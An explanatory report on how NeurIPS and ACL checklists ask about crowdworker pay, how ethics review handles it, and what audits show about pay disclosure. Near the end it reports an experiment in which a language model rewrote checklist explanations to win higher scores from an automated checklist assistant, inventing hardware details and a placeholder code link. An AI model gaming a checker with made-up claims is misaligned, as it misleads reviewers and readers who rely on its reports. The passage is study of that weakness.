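ACL Rolling Review (ARR) also discourages its ethics reviewers from relying on national laws, because a paper may come from another country. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* includes a sample review that makes this mistake by criticizing authors for paying less than £8.91 an hour, the UK minimum wage at the time. ARR suggests that the reviewer instead ask whether annotators received at least "a local living minimum wage". Similarly, a reviewer should ask about ethics review in general instead of demanding approval from an IRB, which is an American institution.

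This is sensible advice for an international conference, but "a local living minimum wage" conflates the legal minimum with a living wage, which can be very different. The advice also means the two organizations could treat the same study differently. A NeurIPS reviewer could object to $3 an hour in India because it is below the US minimum, while ARR tells its ethics reviewers not to make that argument.

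### What happens after authors answer

NeurIPS rejects a paper without review (desk rejection) if the checklist is missing. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "N/A", and the template asks them to add a short justification. Reviewers, the area chairs who oversee them and any ethics reviewers can see the answers. Reviewers treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation.

NeurIPS and ACL generally don't reject a paper for a justified "no." Most of the questions are about what the paper includes, and Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted reviewers to reward authors for disclosing their work's limitations. If every "no" endangered a paper, authors would have a strong incentive to answer "yes" even when it was untrue.

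A "no" to the NeurIPS pay question therefore means the paper leaves out some of the requested information, not that workers earned too little. Authors can also answer "yes" if they paid very little. Authors who know they paid less than the Code allows should answer "no" to question 9 and explain the special circumstances.

The "N/A" option is less clear. In the general instructions, it can mean "Not Available", which might suit a team that doesn't know what its labeling contractor paid workers. But under the guidance for question 14, "N/A" is only for papers with no crowdsourcing or human subjects, so the team should probably answer "no" and say that it doesn't know the wage.

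Reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper for a possible violation of the NeurIPS Code. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, and the authors can respond. Ethics reviewers can't reject it, but the program chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* describes the main purpose of ethics review as giving authors feedback, with rejection reserved for rare, gross violations. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers and chairs flagged 502 submissions that year, or 3.77% of the total, for ethical concerns of all types.

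The 2026 review form has no category for wages, so it isn't obvious where a reviewer should record a concern about pay. Its categories include privacy, discrimination and environmental impact. The closest is "Improper research involving human subjects", but many annotators may not be human subjects. A reviewer who is certain of a violation can tick a general box for clear major concerns. NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate after publication, and its penalties include revoking a paper's published status.

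ACL Rolling Review (ARR) may desk-reject a paper if its checklist is missing or if the authors systematically fail to identify the relevant sections or justify their answers. ARR also warns in its call for papers that "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" can lead to desk rejection. Explaining honestly why a wage is missing is therefore much safer than falsely answering "yes".

Ethics reviewers get involved only if someone flags the paper and an ethics chair agrees that it needs closer examination. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) tells reviewers that using human annotators doesn't by itself justify a full ethics review, though "potential exploitation" may. An incomplete checklist doesn't justify one either, and reviewers should raise it with the editor handling the paper.

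This saves ethics reviewers' time, but it makes underpayment hard to detect when authors leave out the wage, because there is no low figure to flag. In *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a compilation of guidance for ACL conferences, Li and Ducel class annotation without proper pay disclosure as a straightforward ethical issue. They suggest that conferences warn authors in the call for papers that ethical problems can lead to rejection. In practice, the ordinary reviewer probably has to notice the omission and ask about it.

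Li and Ducel estimate that about 4% of past submissions received a full ethics review. Outcomes differ between conferences, according to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. At the 2025 ACL conference, reviewers and editors flagged 262 papers, and 154 received an ethics review. The conference accepted 36 of them conditionally and rejected 10 on ethical grounds. At EACL 2026, the European conference, 49 of 98 flagged papers received a review, and none was rejected on ethical grounds. The records don't separate pay from other concerns. The organizers of NAACL 2021 acknowledged that their process might not catch every case of a particular problem, such as unfair pay for crowdworkers.

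### Public answers

Publishing the checklists lets people outside the review process check what authors wrote. In 2021, NeurIPS only encouraged authors to publish theirs, but it now includes the final version with every accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review (ARR)'s *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced a similar change for EMNLP, another leading NLP conference, and for later ACL conferences. ARR's call for papers refers to "resuming" publication with ACL 2025, so EMNLP was not the first conference to make the answers public.

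ARR hopes that authors will take more care if they know others can read their answers. Readers can now compare a "yes" to D2 with the section it cites. Workers who recognize a task could also compare the reported time and payment with their own experience, although they would first have to find the paper. By then it may be too late to correct the pay. In *Researchers*, ACL advises people to use the checklist from the start of a project, when they can still change what a task pays.

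### Data that the rules don't reach

The pay questions apply to work that authors commission for the paper they submit. A team that downloads an existing dataset usually has nothing to report, even if the original annotators earned $2 an hour. Hawkins and Mittelstadt point out that many more papers reuse old datasets than collect new data from crowdworkers, and some of those old datasets may come from crowdwork. One underpaid labeling project can therefore support many later papers whose authors never have to discuss the wages. Dataset creators who published before 2021 didn't face the NeurIPS question either.

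The Code of Ethics' rules on privacy, consent and copyright expressly cover all datasets used in a submission, whether public or internal. The wage rule is in a separate part and covers crowdsourcing or contract work that researchers use "as part of your research project". NeurIPS could close some of this gap by asking authors to report what is known about pay for the datasets they reuse, though for older datasets this would often be unknown.

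Companies that buy annotations for a commercial model and never submit a paper about it don't have to answer either checklist. If they do submit a paper, they could argue that an earlier purchase of labels was not part of the research project. NeurIPS lists, as further reading, guidance on responsible sourcing from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups. The guidance covers "data enrichment", the Partnership's term for data work that requires human judgment, such as labeling. A company could follow it even for data it never intends to publish, but NeurIPS doesn't require anyone to do so.

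## Have the checklists changed what researchers report and pay?

In the year NeurIPS introduced its checklist, the share of its crowdsourcing papers that mentioned pay rose from 12% to 54%. The evidence from ACL's conferences is less clear, because reporting there was already improving. No study seems to have compared what workers received before and after the checklists, so their effect on wages is unknown.

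### The jump at NeurIPS

Hawkins and Mittelstadt searched accepted papers for terms such as "Mechanical Turk", "annotator" and "rater", then read the matches. They kept AI papers whose authors had collected new data from crowdworkers, and gave papers the benefit of the doubt if it was unclear whether the authors had used a platform. This left 143 papers from NeurIPS and 128 from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. They also examined AI papers in Springer journals, but only those that used MTurk.

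| Year | NeurIPS papers mentioning pay | ICLR papers mentioning pay | Springer AI papers mentioning pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4% (1 of 24) | 0% (0 of 11) | 14% (12 of 86) |
| 2019 | 11% (4 of 37) | 0% (0 of 30) | 12% (8 of 66) |
| 2020 | 12% (4 of 34) | 13% (3 of 23) | 40% (19 of 47) |
| 2021 | 54% (26 of 48) | 13% (5 of 40) | 29% (22 of 76) |
| 2022 | not studied | 21% (5 of 24) | not studied |

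ICLR is a rough control because it publishes similar research and didn't ask about pay. Its code of ethics, introduced in 2021, required authors to assess and report the need for ethics approval, including for work with annotators, but didn't mention wages. The two conferences had almost the same disclosure rate in 2020, and only NeurIPS's rate jumped the next year. But ICLR's 2021 authors had submitted their papers in autumn 2020, before NeurIPS announced the checklist, so ICLR 2022 is the fairer comparison. Its disclosure rate was 21%, still far below NeurIPS's 54%.

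The samples are small, but the rise at NeurIPS is unlikely to be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the rise, calculated from the counts, is about 25 to 60 percentage points. The ICLR figures are much less informative, because the rate would have stayed at 13% if two fewer papers had mentioned pay in 2022.

The Springer figures are a reason for caution about crediting checklists with higher disclosure. Springer required authors to report ethics approval but didn't ask about pay, yet disclosure of pay rose by 28 points in 2020 and then fell by 11. Its journals range from education to the social effects of AI, so a change in the mix of papers may explain some of this. Still, disclosure can evidently change a lot without a rule on pay. The checklist remains the most plausible cause of the NeurIPS jump, given the jump's size and timing and the fact that the form included a question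 about hourly wages.

The same form included a request for links to IRB approvals where applicable, but this had almost no effect on mentions of ethics review, which went from 18% (6 of 34) to 19% (9 of 48). Many authors may have believed, perhaps correctly, that their annotators were not human subjects. Another likely reason is that authors can quickly add a wage to a finished paper, but they can't get approval for a study they have already run. ICLR's code didn't increase mentions of ethics review either, which appeared in 2 of 23 papers in 2020 and 1 of 40 in 2021.

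Even after the jump, NeurIPS was behind fields with more experience studying people. Among papers that used MTurk, 65% of those in Springer's psychology journals in 2021 mentioned pay, as did 74% of those at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because nearly all the psychology papers studied people's behavior, while most NeurIPS papers asked workers to evaluate outputs.

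A broader audit found that a smaller share of NeurIPS papers reported pay. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to search every paper from the 2021 and 2022 conferences for original data from human participants. Of the papers with such data, 33.6% reported compensation and 53.6% reported ethics review. At AAAI, a general AI conference, 19.5% reported compensation and 9.9% reported ethics review from 2021 to 2023. The lower NeurIPS figure for pay suggests that 54% is too high an estimate for NeurIPS research with people in general, but it doesn't mean that disclosure fell after 2021, because McKee's count wasn't limited to crowdworkers.

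### A slower change at ACL's conferences

Pay disclosure in language technology was rising before any conference had a checklist question about it. Shmueli and colleagues found that 7% of crowdsourcing papers at three leading conferences discussed payment in 2015 and 23% did in 2020. They counted a paper even if it only declared that the wages were ethical. Many of the other papers they counted gave the cost per task or for the whole dataset, which does not show what workers earned per hour.

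*Who Annotates in NLP?* by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) is the largest audit of the period since then. It covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on human annotation, which they found by keyword search in ACL's conferences and journal from 2018 to 2025. They used a language model to record how each paper described its annotators, and checked it against agreed human coding of 41 other papers. The model matched the human coding of compensation for 81% of tasks, and of whether the paper gave a specific amount for 91%. Pairs of human coders agreed with each other slightly more often, 85% and 96% of the time.

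Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported. They then used an interrupted time series to test whether scores changed when the ACL checklist was introduced in 2022. This method fits a straight line to the scores from before a change and extends it to predict later scores without the change. It then estimates whether the actual scores jumped at the change and whether they rose faster or slower afterwards.

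For example, suppose the average score was 40, 42, 44 and 46 in the four years before the checklist. The line predicts 48 for 2022 and 54 for 2025. If the real scores were 49 in 2022 and 52 in 2025, the analysis would show a one-point jump followed by a slower rise.

Scores rose fairly steadily until 2021, modestly in 2022, and then more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. The later slowdown isn't evidence that the checklist slowed progress, because four years is a short period from which to project a trend, and reporting can't keep rising in a straight line forever. Similar rules also existed during the baseline period, since NAACL's ethics review already included questions about fair pay in 2021.

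The figures for pay look much more encouraging:

| What the paper reported about pay | Share of tasks, 2018–2021 | Share of tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Annotators were paid, with a specific amount | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Annotators were paid, no amount given | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Annotators worked for free | 9.0% | 15.3% |

These figures are compatible with the flat overall result because pay is only one of many details in the score. For a task with 12 relevant details, a 26-point rise in pay reporting would lift the average score by only about 2 points. Reporting the specific amount paid doesn't count toward the score. Some other details were reported less often. For example, the share of tasks with a reported number of labelers per item fell from 69% to 63%.

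Because the table compares only two four-year blocks, it also can't separate the checklist's effect from the trend that preceded it. In Shmueli and colleagues' data, disclosure rose by about 5 points a year between 2018 and 2020, from 13% to 23%. If it had continued at that pace, it would have averaged about 20% in 2018–2021 and 40% in 2022–2025, doubling without any checklist. Three years of data are a weak basis for this projection, however.

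Part of the improvement in reporting comes from unpaid work. The audit coded tasks as "free" when the annotators were the authors themselves, volunteers or students doing coursework, and it counted "free" as reporting pay. Without these tasks, the share reporting payment still rose from 31% (218 of 697) to 57% (913 of 1,610). But authors who mentioned payment were hardly more precise about it, giving a specific amount for 64% of paid tasks in the earlier period and 66% in the later one.

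It is also unclear how much of the improvement concerns crowdworkers. Their share of tasks fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, while the share done by named groups such as students, experts and hired assistants rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. A paper counts as reporting payment if it describes its annotators as full-time employees. The published figures don't break down pay disclosure by type of worker, so disclosure may have improved more for experts and research assistants than for crowdworkers.

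### Better planning, existing norms or box-ticking?

Supporters of checklists hope that authors who expect a question about pay will budget for fair pay from the start. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that reporting rules may make researchers think harder before they collect data. The NeurIPS jump is poor evidence for this because the conference announced its checklist only a few months before the 2021 deadline, when many authors had probably already paid their annotators. Most of the jump must therefore reflect a change in what authors wrote. If the checklist changed how researchers plan, the effect would show up in later years, which Hawkins and Mittelstadt didn't study at NeurIPS.

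Individual papers show researchers changing their methods for workers' sake. *Possible Stories* (2022), a dataset for testing commonsense reasoning, dropped the usual requirement for a long record of approved HITs and let anyone on MTurk try a short qualification task instead, citing Kummerfeld's criticism of such requirements. Published arguments about fairness can therefore change practice, but nothing in the paper's explanation suggests that a checklist was responsible.

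That example fits a more modest view, that checklists mostly record norms that are already spreading. Kunilovskaya and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results, and it fits ACL's conferences well. Reporting there was improving before 2022, and ACL and NAACL were already catching up with EMNLP, which had started higher. The explanation doesn't fit NeurIPS, where pay disclosure was almost flat from 2019 to 2020 and then more than quadrupled.

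The harshest view is that authors tick boxes to get their papers accepted. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analyzed 3,214 published checklists from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers were empty or no longer than ten words. In 15.5% of main-track checklists, authors said a whole part didn't apply to their paper but answered "yes" to a question within it. In the part on human annotators, 4.3% of checklists had this contradiction.

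Some of this is clearly careless, but length is a crude measure of quality. "We paid each annotator $15 an hour through Prolific" would count as inadequate at nine words, although it gives a reader most of what they need. The contradictions were also less common in the annotator part than in the part on datasets and code, where the rate was 9.5%. Jinnath and Zhao didn't give separate results for the pay question in their discussion, and they didn't check whether "yes" answers were true. Their study is good evidence that many authors fill in the form hastily, but weak evidence about pay.

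### Can anyone check the answers?

Research on other checklist questions suggests that some "yes" answers are false. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) studied 10,405 responses to an earlier NLP checklist on experimental methods. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" to everything were accepted less often than this pattern predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box without checking. They also cite NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of authors said their code was available, but reviewers who looked could find it for only 27.7% of papers.

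A similar gap for pay would matter to anyone who relied on the checklist answers alone. Hawkins and Mittelstadt avoided this problem in their audit, as did Kunilovskaya and colleagues in theirs, by looking for pay information in the papers themselves. They still had to trust that the reported pay was accurate.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with automatic checking at NeurIPS in 2024. Authors could submit a draft to an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which compared each checklist answer with the paper, and they made 234 submissions. Over 70% of those who answered a follow-up survey found the assistant useful, and two said they would correct a wrong answer. But of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy. In one case the assistant classified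 a paper as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability".

Goldberg and colleagues then had another language model rewrite the authors' explanations to get better scores from the assistant, leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new explanations were made up, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder link to code that didn't exist.

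Today's models are far better than GPT-4 and would probably catch more of these inventions. But even a perfect reading of a paper could only confirm that it states a wage of $15 an hour. Checking whether workers received that wage would require payment records and a reliable measure of how long they worked.

### A disclosed wage is often an estimate

Neither the NeurIPS nor the ACL audit measured wages, and many of the rates papers disclose are partly guesses. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) describes its calculation in unusual detail. The researchers aimed to pay MTurk workers $10 an hour for labeling parts of scientific abstracts. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute on a screen, rounded the time up to whole minutes, and paid 5 cents plus 17 cents a minute.

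The researchers checked the result using an average payment of about 30 cents per abstract. Their biomedical expert took 96 seconds per abstract, which implies $11.36 an hour. MTurk workers in an earlier study took a median of 1.3 minutes, which implies $13.98 an hour. These checks are sensible, but neither uses the time that the workers in this study took. Anyone who needed more than 109 seconds per abstract, just 13 seconds longer than the expert, earned less than $10 an hour.

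Asking workers how long a task took is an imperfect way to calculate their hourly wage. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) cites a finding that workers tend to overestimate their time by 38%. If a task pays $2 and takes 10 minutes, the wage is $12 an hour, but it appears to be $8.70 if workers report 13.8 minutes. Researchers could therefore honestly report quite different wages for the same work, depending on how they measured time.

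An exact rate can also fail to show whether the pay was fair. In its answer to the NeurIPS pay question, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports that two raters recruited through Prolific received £9 an hour. This disclosure is useful, but a reader needs to know where the researchers and raters were to judge whether the rate met the NeurIPS minimum. It would be too low in the UK, for example, where the minimum wage for adults passed £12 an hour in 2025.

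Comparing the wages disclosed in papers before and after 2021 wouldn't show whether pay improved, because researchers who pay well have more reason to mention it. Suppose five teams pay $15 an hour and five pay $5. Before the checklist, only two teams disclose their rate, and both pay $15. Afterwards, six teams disclose, four that pay $15 and two that pay $5. The average disclosed wage falls from $15 to $11.67, even though no team has changed what it pays.

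A better test would use platform records of what researchers paid and how long workers took, including when researchers didn't disclose this. The two large sets of MTurk wage records end too early. The browser plug-in logs stop in January 2017 and the CloudResearch records at the end of 2019, more than a year before NeurIPS first asked authors about pay.
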